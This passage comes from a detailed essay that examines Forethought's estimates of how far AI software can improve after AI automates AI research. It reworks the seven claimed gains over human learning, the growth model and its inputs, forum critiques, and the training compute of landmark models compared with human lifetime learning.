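A company with 1,000 researchers would then have 1,000 human-equivalents per researcher, close to the 900 in the definition. At 1e21 FLOP/s, a 1e28 FLOP training run takes 1e7 seconds, or just under four months, which is also reasonable. The numbers are consistent with one another, but that isn't evidence that AI researchers will take 1e28 FLOP to train. If the first AI researchers took 1e27 FLOP, the gap would be 3 OOMs.

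The estimate also depends on the starting point, because weaker AI systems may make many of the easier improvements before ASARA exists. Forethought adds 3 OOMs to both ends of the range when it starts the forecast from earlier AI, giving 9 to 19 OOMs of headroom. The usual range of 6 to 16 therefore measures the room left once ASARA exists, not how far the software of 2025 was from its limits.

### Seven ways to improve on human learning

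For the second gap, Forethought lists seven ways a machine could learn more efficiently than a person and guesses how much each would improve efficiency.

| Gain over human learning | Factor | OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| More data | 10 to 100,000 | 1 to 5 |
| More relevant data | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 |
| Better data | 3 to 300 | 0.5 to 2.5 |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 | 0.5 to 2 |
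| Extending the differences between people | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 |
| Better learning algorithms | 3 to 30 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Better coordination | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 |
| All seven multiplied | 7,290 to 9e13 | 3.9 to 14.0 |

Three of the gains concern data. First, people may get too little data for the size of their brains, an argument that needs its own calculation. Second, much of the data they do get is irrelevant to their eventual work. Third, even the relevant material is usually far from ideal. Students learn much faster when an outstanding teacher has carefully organised the material, and AI could prepare even better lessons, including demonstrations of work that no human could do.

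The physical constraints come from the brain being three-dimensional tissue, which signals take time to cross. A synapse can adjust only to what happens near it, whereas gradient descent updates every part of an artificial network at once. The brain also can't reuse one set of connection strengths in several places, as the networks behind language models do. Forethought notes two disadvantages for AI. Chips have their own constraints, such as how fast they can fetch data from memory. Developers also can't adapt the hardware and the learning algorithm to each other if the chips stay the same, as evolution could with the brain's.

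The range for human differences is based on a rough calculation. Davidson and Houlden suggest that combining the best existing mutations, and making more changes of the same kind, might raise intelligence by more than 100 IQ points. At 30 points for each doubling of lifetime compute, 100 points corresponds to 3.3 doublings, or a factor of ten.

Better learning algorithms are possible because evolution searches blindly and keeps poor designs, such as the giraffe nerve that runs down the neck and back up to end close to where it started. The brain's learning algorithm also has to fit in the genome, while AI could write much longer ones or build knowledge in directly. The last gain, coordination, comes from AIs exchanging their internal states instead of putting thoughts into words. It doesn't fit well with the other gains, because it improves what a team can do and may not reduce the compute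 needed to train any single AI.

Multiplying the lower ends gives about 4 OOMs, and multiplying the upper ends gives about 14. Davidson and Houlden lowered the upper limit to 10 by judgement, because 14 seemed extremely high to them and some of the gains might overlap. They had first given the upper total as 12, and when a forum reader pointed out that it was 14, Davidson corrected it but kept the limit at 10.

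Overlap between the gains should lower both the top and the bottom of the range. If two of the gains with a minimum of 3 were the same gain, the smallest product would fall from 7,290 to 2,430. If the gains are separate, the range should narrow and its bottom should rise, because seven independent guesses are unlikely all to be too high or all too low. If each guess's range has a 90% chance of containing the true value and the errors follow bell curves, the 90% range for the product is about 6.5 to 11.4 OOMs. Its middle is 8.9 OOMs, compared with 7 for Forethought's range. Uncertainty about the gain from more data accounts for two thirds of the variance in this calculation, so that gain deserves the closest look.

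### The undertrained brain

The argument for more data applies a rule about language models to people. DeepMind's Chinchilla experiments suggested that, for a fixed amount of training compute, models perform best with about 20 tokens of training text per parameter.

Forethought treats each of the brain's roughly 1e14 synapses as a parameter and compares them with the 1e9 data points it allows for 30 years of learning. By the Chinchilla rule, a brain of that size should get

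20 × 1e14 = 2e15 data points.

At one per second, that would take 63 million years. People get about two million times less, so by this standard their brains are severely "undertrained".

A designer who could ignore biology would make the brain smaller and teach it for longer. Training a neural network takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, so with 20 tokens per parameter

training compute = 6 × parameters × (20 × parameters) = 120 × parameters².

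The best learner for a human's compute budget of 1e24 FLOP would have about 9e10 parameters and train on about 1.8e12 tokens. It would have about a thousandth as many connections as a brain and, at one data point per second, would need 58,000 years to see that data. No animal could live that long, which is why Forethought thinks evolution may instead have produced large brains that learn from little data.

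To size the gain, Forethought asked how little compute a well-proportioned model would need to perform as well as one with 1e14 parameters and only 1e9 data points. A chart suggested a saving of just over 5 OOMs. The AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu then wrote code to calculate it properly and got 4.5 OOMs, which would reduce the compute for human-level performance to

1e24 ÷ 10^4.5 ≈ 3e19 FLOP.

Taken literally, this can't be right. By the same formula, 3e19 FLOP is enough to train a model with about 500 million parameters on 10 billion tokens. OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, had three times as many parameters and was far from able to do an adult's job. A brain evidently gets much more out of its data than the Chinchilla formula predicts for an artificial network of the same size.

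The calculation makes at least three assumptions that could explain the discrepancy. It equates a synapse with a parameter and a second of experience with a token, and it assumes that the brain's learning algorithm improves with data in the same way a language model does. Forethought acknowledges that the brain's best balance of size and data could be completely different.

The second assumption makes a large difference. With 1e14 parameters, almost all the predicted error comes from lack of data, so to match a brain that gets ten times as many data points, a well-proportioned model needs ten times as many tokens and ten times as many parameters, and therefore 100 times as much compute. If people process ten data points per second, the gain falls from 4.5 OOMs to 2.5, and at 100 per second it falls to 0.5. Nobody knows the right number, because the eyes alone take in far more than one token's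 worth of information each second, but most of it repeats the previous second.

The biological argument makes some gain from longer training seem likely, because lifespan limits how much any animal can learn and nothing similar limits a machine. The Chinchilla calculation, however, gives little reason to estimate that gain at a factor of 100,000 rather than a factor of ten.

### Counting the same gain twice

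A forecaster who counts only the focused hours in a human lifetime can't also claim the full gain from more relevant data. Forethought's minimum factor of 3 comes from AI studying for 24 hours a day instead of eight, so a lifetime figure of 3.2e23 FLOP already includes it:

Counting every hour: 1e28 ÷ 1e24 × 3 = 3e4, or 4.5 OOMs

Counting focused hours and claiming the gain again: 1e28 ÷ 3.2e23 × 3 ≈ 9.4e4, or 5.0 OOMs.

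The correct estimate of remaining software gains is 4.5 OOMs, however many human hours are counted. Counting fewer hours moves the milestone closer to the limits without changing the limits, so the gap before the milestone grows and the gap after it shrinks by the same amount. Counting only 10,000 hours of practice already removes more than the tenfold gain at the top of the range.

The undertrained-brain calculation also links the two gaps. Its result is about 3e19 FLOP regardless of how much computation a brain does, because it depends only on the number of synapses and data points. If human learning took 1e25 FLOP instead of 1e24, the gap from ASARA would shrink from 4 OOMs to 3, but the gain from more data would grow from 4.5 OOMs to 5.5. Forethought's total doesn't include this offset because it uses a fixed range of 1 to 5 OOMs for the gain from more data.

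Another problem with adding the two gaps is that AI already has several of the advantages on the list. Developers train language models by gradient descent, on far more text than anyone could read, and the networks reuse their weights. ASARA would presumably have these advantages too, yet Forethought still assumes that it takes 10,000 times as much compute as a person. To get the full headroom, researchers would have to discover what makes the brain so efficient and combine it with everything machines already do better. That may be possible, but some of the brain's efficiency could depend on features that the seven gains would replace, such as its huge number of connections. In that case, the gains wouldn't simply multiply.

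### More capability or less compute

Better software lets developers train an equally capable AI with less compute, which Forethought calls moving "downwards", or a more capable AI with the same compute, which it calls moving "upwards". The 4 to 10 orders of magnitude beyond human learning are upward gains. Forethought thinks the downward limits could be much closer, because no one could train a human-level AI with the compute that GPT-4 uses for a single forward pass.

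Applying the whole headroom downwards shows why. Starting from ASARA's 1e28 FLOP, the two ends of the range would leave

1e28 ÷ 1e6 = 1e22 FLOP

1e28 ÷ 1e16 = 1e12 FLOP.

At the standard rate, a brain performs 1e22 FLOP in about four months and 1e12 FLOP in a millisecond. Learning a profession with four months' worth of brain activity is hard to imagine but perhaps not absurd. A millisecond's worth is far too little, so the upper end makes sense only as an upward gain.

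An upward gain is harder to picture. If software improved by 6 OOMs, a 1e28 FLOP training run would produce an AI as capable as one trained with 1e34 FLOP using ASARA's original software. With 16 OOMs, the equivalent would be 1e44 FLOP. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose estimate Forethought cites, guesses that a million-fold increase in effective compute might let a company run 1,000 times as many copies, each thinking four times as fast and considerably more capable. Nobody has a comparable guess for 16 OOMs based on experience.

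Effective compute may also stop being a good measure of ability long before then. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that much recent progress has come from training AI on problems whose answers a computer can check. Performance might level off in fields without such checks, even with unlimited effective compute. Software improvements could then add many OOMs of effective compute while AI remained worse than people at some kinds of work.

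Adding upward and downward gains together is a weak point in Forethought's estimate. Human learning shows that 1e24 FLOP can be enough for expert ability, which is a downward gain of 4 OOMs from ASARA. Adding this to the upward gains assumes that a learning algorithm 10,000 times more efficient at the human level would keep the same advantage in a run of 1e28 FLOP. That much compute equals 10,000 human lifetimes, and no brain has learned for that long. A brain-like algorithm might stop improving after a few lifetimes, or it might benefit from the extra experience even more than current AI does.

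### What limits the gains

Critics on an online forum objected that nothing in the argument rules out much larger gains. One asked why the gain from better data should be at most 300-fold, rather than 3,000-fold or 3-million-fold. The same critic thought known physical limits barely constrain how good a learning algorithm could be, and worried that a 40-page paper with simulations would make readers overestimate the evidence for its ranges.

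Davidson conceded much of this. He agreed that the range for better learning algorithms was especially poorly supported, because it was essentially a catch-all for improvements the other six left out. He had asked various people how machines might learn more efficiently than the brain and to guess the size of each gain, then had others review the results. He accepted that the true uncertainty was much wider than the paper's range, and that a wider range would make very large software intelligence explosions more likely. He thought a week of research and expert interviews could substantially improve the estimate.

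He still maintained that the exercise was informative. The interviews turned up several important ways to improve on the brain, when they might have turned up none. Readers can also check roughly where some of the numbers come from, such as those for relevant data and human differences. 10 OOMs is already more than the total efficiency gain in many technologies.

The critics are right that little evidence supports the upper end of the range, but little supports the lower end either, which is a reason to widen the range in both directions. Most of the minimum gains are factors of 3, and no experiment shows that each is at least that large. If half of them were unavailable on ordinary AI chips, the gap beyond human learning would be below 4 OOMs.

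Software gains must have some ceiling. Forethought's earlier paper on software intelligence explosions notes that a fixed set of chips can run only a finite number of different programs, and one of them must be the best. But there are so many possible programs that this argument doesn't help us estimate where the ceiling is.

Other technologies give a rough sense of scale. Another forum reader noted that the cost of transistors fell by about 8 OOMs between 1969 and 2005, so gains of this size do happen. Davidson replied that transistors started out much worse than anything evolution had produced, while the second gap starts from the brain. As a closer comparison, he estimated how far energy efficiency could improve on the brain before reaching Landauer's limit. The brain manages about 5e13 FLOP per joule, and he put the limit for ordinary computing at about 3e19:

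3e19 ÷ 5e13 = 6e5, or about 6 OOMs.

That falls inside the range of 4 to 10 OOMs. But it describes the energy that computation uses, and no law of physics sets a similar minimum for the computation that learning requires.

Measured software gains have been much smaller. According to Forethought, Epoch AI found that the training compute needed to match GPT-2 fell by 2 OOMs in three years, and found no examples of much larger gains over any period. Davidson and Houlden cited this as a reason to doubt their own estimate. A forum reader replied that the GPT-2 result measures downward progress (reaching the same capability with less compute), where the limits should be closer, and Davidson agreed that this weakened the case against a high ceiling. He suggested measuring upward progress directly by training the best model possible today with GPT-2's compute, then using 2019 scaling trends to estimate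 how much compute 2019 software would have needed to match it.

A result from September 2026 comes close to measuring both kinds of gain. In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), the AI company Magic matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a model with downloadable weights, using about one-fiftieth of the compute. This is a downward gain of 1.7 OOMs over another developer's recipe. Magic then spent about $4 million training a model with ten times as much compute, and this model predicted text better than any open base model. Magic estimates from scaling trends that reaching this level would otherwise have cost more than $100 million, which implies an upward gain of at least 25 times, or 1.4 OOMs.

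These gains are measured between two recipes, so they can add to the improvements that both developers had already made since GPT-2. They show that software still had room to improve in 2026, but they provide little evidence about whether a further 6 OOMs are possible, let alone 16.

### How other forecasters treat the limit

Forethought's estimates have changed slightly. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) assumed 1e29 FLOP for the first top-human-level AI, 5 OOMs more than human lifetime learning. Their summary gives a total of about 13 OOMs, while the main text adds 7 OOMs beyond the brain and gets 12. The difference matches a change in the upper end of the range for gains beyond the brain. Forethought's supporting note of February 2025 used a range of 4 to 12 OOMs, with a midpoint of 8, and cutting the top to 10 lowers the midpoint to 7.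 The August paper also uses 7 OOMs but assumes 1e28 FLOP for the AI, so its midpoint for the total is 11.

These totals depend on the same lifetime figure and much the same list of gains, so their agreement isn't independent evidence for them. Davidson and colleagues didn't assume that AI would use all the headroom. In one of their scenarios, a software intelligence explosion slows down after about 3 OOMs, before it reaches human learning efficiency.

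*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also starts from human learning. It estimates that language models are very roughly 100,000 times less efficient learners than people, again a gap of 5 OOMs, and places the upper bound on efficiency far above the brain's. In its scenario for a software feedback loop, effective training compute grows a million-fold within a decade. That gain of 6 OOMs would take software about 1 OOM past human efficiency.

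Forecasters outside this group mostly don't use the lifetime figure when they consider how far software can improve. AI 2027 set out a series of milestones for AI ability and estimated how long human researchers would need to get from each one to the next. Forethought converted these estimates into years of progress at the recent rate, putting AI 2027's superintelligent AI researcher about six years beyond ASARA and AI that surpasses people in every field perhaps four years beyond that. At one OOM per year, the scenario requires about 10 OOMs of headroom, close to the middle of Forethought's range. The conversion is very rough, and it measures the progress in the scenario rather than the limit on software progress.

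The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, has since replaced that forecast. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) argues that benchmark performance is now better evidence than comparisons with the brain for how much effective compute very capable AI will need. It extrapolates the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. After AI takes over research in the model, progress eventually levels off at the "limits of intelligence". The group reports that these limits usually have little effect on how fast AI reaches superintelligence, which it defines by comparison with the best human experts. In most of its simulations, AI evidently reaches superintelligence well before those limits, so their position matters less for that result than for a forecast of the total gain.

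According to the AI Futures Project, Epoch AI's GATE model of AI and the economy follows Cotra in using biological estimates to work out how much training compute AI needs to do all human work. Like Cotra's report, it estimates where full automation begins, not how much software can improve afterwards. Writing for Epoch in 2025, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubted that a software intelligence explosion would last for more than one OOM of algorithmic progress. If they are right, AI would stop far short of human learning efficiency, and the size of the second gap would make no difference.

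*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) instead studies software intelligence explosions without any ceiling. It counts progress as an explosion only if it keeps accelerating as AI technology improves without limit. This requires AI to get cheaper to run fast enough and to take over more kinds of research task fast enough. Both conditions hold in 49% of the simulations. No explosion could meet this definition if there were a finite ceiling, because progress would eventually have to slow down. The 49% is therefore an estimate of how likely the feedback is to be strong enough to sustain itself, and it doesn't depend on how far software is from its limits.

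Ord goes furthest in separating the possible ceilings, which Forethought combines into one number. Even perfect reasoning couldn't predict a chaotic system or replace every experiment. Neural networks may have a lower ceiling, since the best possible one might be far worse than some other kind of algorithm on the same chips. AI may also lack the data to learn certain skills, particularly those that people can't easily put into words. Progress could stall before any of these limits if flaws in the AI that starts the process keep it from finding better software. The seven gains concern how efficiently a machine could learn with the right software, not whether an AI could find that software.

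## How much does the uncertainty about the brain change the forecasts?

The uncertainty about the brain moves the headroom estimate by only one OOM at each end. Suppose that training ASARA takes 1e28 FLOP. If human lifetime learning takes 1e21 FLOP, the gap between them is 7 OOMs, and if it takes 1e27 FLOP the gap is 1 OOM. Adding the 4 to 10 OOMs that Forethought allows for gains beyond human learning gives

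1 + 4 = 5 OOMs

7 + 10 = 17 OOMs.

The published range is 6 to 16 OOMs. A millionfold uncertainty about human learning widens it only a little because Forethought had already put this gap at 2 to 6 OOMs, which allows for 4 OOMs of uncertainty.

Most of the published range comes from the guessed gains beyond human learning, which span 6 of its 10 OOMs, while the human gap spans 4. If the two are independent and have similarly shaped distributions, the guessed gains account for 36/52, or 69%, of the variance. Even with the full range of lifetime totals, uncertainty about the brain would only match uncertainty about the guessed gains, at 6 OOMs each.

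Headroom measures how far software could improve, but not how fast. Forethought uses a growth model to estimate the speed, and whether an extra order of magnitude of headroom matters in that model depends on the other inputs.

### A model in four lines

The model starts when ASARA takes over research at an AI company. It holds the number of chips fixed and advances one doubling of software at a time. A doubling of software means any improvement that helps research as much as running twice as many copies of the AI on the same chips. Each step has four lines:

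software = 2 × software

time = time + doubling time

next doubling time = doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

next r = r − (starting r ÷ doublings from start to ceiling)

The returns to software R&D, r, are the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Better software supplies more research effort, but further improvements get harder to find. Each doubling takes less time than the one before if r is above 1, because the extra effort outweighs the extra difficulty, and more time if r is below 1.

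The other parameter, p, measures how much extra researchers help when they work at the same time. Doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace of progress by 2^p, so if p is 0.3, the pace rises by about 23%. Forethought gets 0.3 by multiplying 0.6, which accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work, by 0.5, the share of progress that comes from labour rather than from computing power for experiments.

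The last line uses the lifetime figure. Forethought lowers r by the same amount at every doubling, so r reaches zero at the effective limits. Halfway to those limits, counted in doublings, r is half its starting value. Progress therefore begins to slow long before software reaches the limits. A starting r of 1.2 falls to 1 after a sixth of the distance, and a starting r of 2.4 does so after 58%.

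Nobody has evidence that returns decline in a straight line. Forethought says the assumption could be badly wrong in either direction. Returns might collapse early if further gains require huge experiments, or they might stay steady until the last order of magnitude.

### The inputs and the published results

Forethought ran the model many times, drawing each input at random from a range.

| Input | Low | Median | High |
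|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress from ASARA | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Starting r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to effective limits, in years of progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The estimate of the speed-up comes mostly from asking people. Five AI researchers gave answers that imply software progress would be 10 times faster, or 28 times faster when they estimated each source of improvement separately. A survey for AI 2027 implied 21 times, and a simple economic formula gave 15. Forethought chose a lower figure, a median of 8, because AI systems that came before ASARA would already have made some of the easy improvements.

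The median for r starts from data. Epoch AI estimated that the efficiency of training image-recognition systems doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of the number of researchers. Forethought then made a chain of adjustments:

- up to 2.8, because more efficient training also produces more capable AI
- up to 4, for improvements made after the main training run
- down to 3, because computing power for experiments would stop growing
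- down to 1.7, because researchers could no longer find easy gains by moving to larger hardware
- down to 1.2, because returns should worsen as software approaches its limits.

The adjustments are larger than the gap between the final estimate and 1, the value that separates acceleration from slowdown. A modest change to any of them could move the median to the other side of 1.

These were the results:

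| Progress from software alone | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years' worth | 18% | 12% |

Forethought advises trusting at most one significant figure, so the results for one year are about 60% and 20%. A year of progress here means the progress AI made in a typical recent year from hardware and software combined.

Forethought tested two changes to the model's structure. In the first, each new AI has to be trained from scratch, and developers use part of every software gain to shorten training runs. This barely changed the results. The second begins before ASARA, with AI speeding up research gradually over five years. Because of the earlier start, Forethought raised the median r to 1.7 and the distance to the limits to between 9 and 19 years. These higher values mainly affected the most dramatic outcomes. The chance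 of 3 years' progress in one year rose only to 59%, but the chance of 10 years' progress rose to 32%.

### Moving the ceiling by hand

The counts below are hand calculations from the model's four lines, using the median p of 0.3, and they show what each input does. Forethought did not publish them. Forethought assumes that software had been doubling every 3 months, so a speed-up of 8 makes the first doubling take 3 ÷ 8 = 0.375 months, or about 11 days. Reaching the ceilings of 24, 44 and 64 doublings would take 6, 11 and 16 years at the earlier rate of four doublings a year.

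| Starting r | Ceiling of 24 doublings | Ceiling of 44 | Ceiling of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| 1.2 | 19 | 26 | 31 |
| 2.4 | 24 | 43 | 61 |

*Approximate doublings of software in the first year after ASARA*

If the initial pace held, software would double 32 times in the year. At the median r of 1.2, it doubles fewer times than that under all three ceilings, because the early acceleration is slight and r soon drops below 1. The median case is a big jump in speed followed by a long slowdown.

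The ceiling matters most when returns (r) are high. With r at 0.6, raising the ceiling from 24 doublings to 64 adds only two doublings, because progress slows from the start and never gets near the limits. With r at 2.4, the same change adds 37. Software reaches the lowest ceiling in less than six months. Under the highest ceiling, it doubles about every 14 hours at its fastest and completes 50 doublings in under four months.

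To isolate the effect of uncertainty about the brain, we can fix the gains beyond human learning at their midpoint of 7 OOMs. Headroom then ranges from 8 OOMs if lifetime learning takes 1e27 FLOP to 14 OOMs if it takes 1e21 FLOP, or 32 to 56 doublings at four per OOM. With r at 1.2, the first year brings between 22 and 29 doublings, a small difference for a millionfold change in the lifetime figure. Changing r from 0.6 to 2.4 has a larger effect, moving the first-year count from 11 to 43 doublings with the ceiling held at 44.

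If r is 2.4, the same range of lifetime totals gives 32 to 54 doublings. So the brain estimate matters to someone who expects high returns but makes almost no difference to someone who expects low ones.

### Converting doublings into years

Converting these counts into years of progress is harder than it should be because Forethought's calculation uses "year" in more than one sense.

Forethought equates a year of progress both with one OOM and, in its notes, with four doublings. A factor of ten is only 3.3 doublings, but that small mismatch isn't the main problem. The four doublings are a year of *software* progress, and Forethought assumes that software supplied just half of all progress, with growing hardware supplying the rest. To match a full year of recent progress with the chips held fixed, software has to do the work of both:

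4 doublings × 2 = 8 doublings.

At 8 doublings per year, 3 years of progress takes 24 doublings and 10 years takes 80. The median case has 26 doublings, or about 3.2 years of progress, which is consistent with a published estimate that the chance of at least 3 years is slightly more than half.

If the ceiling can't be higher than 64 doublings, software can never deliver more than 8 years of progress. But the published chance of at least 10 years is 18%, so the simulations must have converted the ceiling differently.

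In an experiment with Forethought's online version of the model, Lukas Finnveden fixed r at its maximum of 3.6, so that little except the ceiling could stop progress. The chance of 10 years' progress in one year came out at about 60%, which is also the chance that a number drawn uniformly from between 6 and 16 is above 10. Each year of distance to the limits therefore seems to allow a full year of total progress, or 8 doublings, which would put the ceilings between 48 and 128 doublings.

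Starting from orders of magnitude (OOMs) gives a similar answer. Forethought assumes that each doubling of training efficiency is worth about two doublings of software, because it makes the AI more capable as well as cheaper. Eleven OOMs of training efficiency are 36.5 doublings, which are worth about 73 doublings of software. This is closer to 88 (11 × 8) than to 44 (11 × 4).

Running the four lines with a ceiling of 88 gives between 35 and 36 doublings in the first year when r is 1.2 and about 82 when r is 2.4, equivalent to about 4.4 and 10.3 years of progress. The hand calculations with lower ceilings are therefore better for comparing inputs than for predicting how many years of progress to expect. Under either conversion, a higher ceiling adds much more progress when returns are high.

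### What else depends on the brain rate

So far, the brain's compute rate has affected only the height of the ceiling, but it also determines how many human-equivalents a company can run on its 1e21 FLOP/s. In the standard case, that number is a million.

If the brain rate is 1e17 FLOP/s, the lifetime total rises to 1e26 FLOP, the gap falls from 4 OOMs to 2, and the headroom, using the midpoint for later gains, falls from 11 OOMs to 9. Changing only the ceiling, from 44 doublings to 36, lowers the first-year count from 26 to 23 or 24, which seems a minor correction.

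The same company, however, can now run only

1e21 ÷ 1e17 = 1e4 human-equivalents.

If it employed 1,000 researchers, that is ten for each of them, far from the 900-fold increase in research labour that defines ASARA. Forethought's economic formula shows what this does to the initial speed-up. It raises the number of parallel copies to the power of 0.3 and their thinking speed to the power of 0.5. Thirty copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, give

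30^0.3 × 30^0.5 ≈ 2.8 × 5.5 ≈ 15.

If ten human-equivalents are divided evenly into about 3.2 copies, each thinking 3.2 times as fast as a human, the formula gives 1.4 × 1.8, or about 2.5. The table applies the formula to three values for the brain's computing rate. All three cases use the same even division, 1e28 FLOP for training and 1e21 FLOP/s for running the AI.

| Brain rate (FLOP/s) | Lifetime total (FLOP) | Gap in OOMs | Human-equivalents per researcher | Initial speed-up from the formula |
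|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e13 | 1e22 | 6 | 100,000 | 100 |
| 1e15 | 1e24 | 4 | 1,000 | 16 |
| 1e17 | 1e26 | 2 | 10 | 2.5 |

A higher brain rate reduces both the headroom and the initial speed-up. Going from 1e15 to 1e17 cuts the formula's speed-up by a factor of about six. Applying the same cut to Forethought's median of 8 gives 1.3, which is below the bottom of its range. With that speed-up and a ceiling of 36 doublings, the model gives only about five doublings in the first year, compared with the four a year already occurring without ASARA. The exact figure is uncertain because Forethought's median isn't taken straight from the formula, but the drop is far bigger than the lower ceiling alone would cause.

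One could object that an AI this limited isn't ASARA, and that the forecast should start later, when the company can run enough human-equivalents to meet the definition. It would need 100 times as much computing power, or 1e23 FLOP/s. If it also trained its AI on those chips for as long as before, training would take 1e30 FLOP, and the gap would be

log10(1e30 ÷ 1e26) = 4 OOMs.

This is the standard gap again. On this reading, a higher brain rate delays ASARA but does not change the software explosion that follows, much as a higher rate leads to a later arrival date in Cotra's lifetime anchor.

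The remaining possibility is that ASARA arrives on schedule, with 1e28 FLOP of training, and does a human expert's work on 1e15 FLOP/s even though the brain uses 1e17 FLOP/s. The AI would then already run 100 times more efficiently than the brain, and may have used up some of the gains that Forethought places beyond human learning. Anyone who changes only the gap is making this assumption, probably without noticing. The assumption also removes the per-FLOP match that made the comparison between the AI and the person fair.

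The lifetime figure affects r as well. In the last of the adjustments to r, Forethought assumed that software was about 10 OOMs from its limits, so that r would lose a tenth of its value, 0.17, with each OOM of progress. It allowed for 3 OOMs by 2030, which took r from 1.7 to about 1.2. Using the 8 OOMs of headroom that go with a lifetime total of 1e27 FLOP gives

1.7 − 3 × (1.7 ÷ 8) ≈ 1.06,

and the 14 OOMs that go with 1e21 FLOP give about 1.34. Both are above 1, but at 1.06 there is hardly any acceleration left. Forethought draws r and the distance to the limits independently, which misses this connection. If low ceilings tend to come with low returns, and high ceilings with high returns, both very small and very large explosions are more likely than the simulations show.

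### The argument over precision

The forum critic who worried that readers would overestimate the evidence for the headroom also complained that the whole model was far more detailed than anyone's knowledge of its inputs. The critic contrasted the simulations and the growth equations borrowed from economics with the source of some of the numbers. Forethought got much of the estimated speed-up, for instance, by asking five people at AI companies to guess. Another commenter argued that a process is only as accurate as its least accurate input, and that an openly intuitive guess may be better than an elaborate calculation.

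Davidson replied that the model is only four lines of code, and that the paper is long because it approaches each input from several angles. Dropping some of them, he said, would make the estimates worse. He also argued that writing the model down lets other people see what follows from the assumptions and substitute their own. But he sympathized with the worry about false precision. He said he had cut caveats from a draft after reviewers found them excessive, and he agreed to remove the word "exactly" from a sentence saying the paper evaluates how dramatic the explosion would be.

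Davidson is right that the model isn't hiding anything complicated. Finnveden showed that its main results can be roughly reconstructed without simulations. If r stays at 1, getting 3 years of progress in one year takes an initial speed-up of more than 6, because software has to make up for the missing hardware growth. The median speed-up is 8 and the median r is 1.2, so the chance should be somewhat better than even. For 10 years of progress, r has to be above 1 and the ceiling has to be more than 10 years away. Each has a chance of about 60%, and

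0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

When Finnveden kept r constant until software reached its ceiling, the online model gave 33%. Letting r decline gradually, as Forethought does, lowers the figure to about 18%.

But this reconstruction also supports the critic. The 60% chance that r is above 1 follows from the range Forethought chose for r, 0.4 to 3.6, and the 60% chance of a distant ceiling follows from the range it chose there, 6 to 16. The simulations combine these judgements correctly but add no evidence for them. A reader who would have chosen different ranges has no reason to adopt the 18%.

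The evidence for r is thin too. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* attributes the disagreement among experts to a lack of strong evidence, and says that empirical work so far has relied on flawed data and models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* identifies two errors in some earlier analyses. They underestimated how fast software had been improving, and correcting this makes an explosion more likely. They also ignored that some innovations help mainly in larger training runs. A company with a fixed supply of chips couldn't keep moving to larger runs to find more such innovations, which makes an explosion less likely.

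Holding the chips fixed is a cautious assumption, because companies would presumably keep buying them. In a forum reply, Davidson estimated that hardware growth at its recent rate would add half a year of progress to each calendar year, or perhaps a full year once its effect on software research is included. AI research could also speed up without an explosion. Forethought's *Speed-up calculator* estimates by how much, assuming that computing power keeps growing exponentially after automation. Part of the gain comes from AI researchers increasing in number and quality faster than a human workforce does.

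Finnveden objected to the ceiling, which Forethought had cut from 14 OOMs to 10. He didn't find 14 so extreme, since the question is what arbitrarily powerful technology could achieve and there is little to compare that with. Some of the seven gains might also exceed the maximum Forethought gave them. For example, the gain from avoiding the irrelevant material people spend time on was supposed to be at least a factor of 3 to 10, but the calculation capped it at 10.

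In response, Davidson raised the top of the range from 10 OOMs to 16 and ran the model again. The chance of 3 years' progress in a year hardly changed. The chances of 10 years' progress in one year and in four months each rose by about 10 percentage points, from about 15%. The chance of 15 years' progress in four months rose from almost zero to about 10%. He thought 16 seemed too high but called it a reasonable choice.

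Davidson also cautioned, in the other direction, that r might fall faster than the model assumes. If r is 4 when ASARA arrives and the limits are 15 OOMs away, the model's straight-line decline keeps r above 1 for the first 11 OOMs. He thought there was a good chance that r would fall below 1 after only a few OOMs, so that progress would be slowing down while most of the headroom was still unused.

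## Has AI training already passed the human figure?

AI training passed the standard estimate of human lifetime learning compute, 1e24 FLOP, by April 2022. It is less certain whether any run has passed 1e27 FLOP, the top of the range for a human lifetime. None of the runs above 1e24 FLOP has produced an AI that can do everything a working adult does.

### Landmark training runs

Developers often publish the size of a language model and the amount of text it trained on, which is enough to estimate its training compute. At about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, took

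6 × 1.75e11 × 3e11 ≈ 3e23 FLOP.

The same formula gives the figures below for Google's PaLM and Meta's Llama 3.1. OpenAI and xAI didn't publish the inputs for GPT-4 and Grok 4, so the figures for those models are estimates from Epoch AI's database.

| Model | Year | Training FLOP | OOMs above 1e24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar | 2019 | 1e23 | −1.0 |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3e23 | −0.5 |
| PaLM | 2022 | 2.5e24 | 0.4 |
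| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2e25 | 1.3 |
| Llama 3.1, largest version | 2024 | 4e25 | 1.6 |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5e26 | 2.7 |
| Most Claude models | 2026 | at most 1e26 | at most 2.0 |

By the standard figure of 1e24 FLOP for a human lifetime of learning, training GPT-4 took as much compute as 20 lifetimes, and training Grok 4 took as much as 500. If a lifetime takes only 1e21 FLOP, AlphaStar's training had already used 100 lifetimes' worth in 2019. If it takes 1e27, Grok 4's training used half a lifetime's worth.

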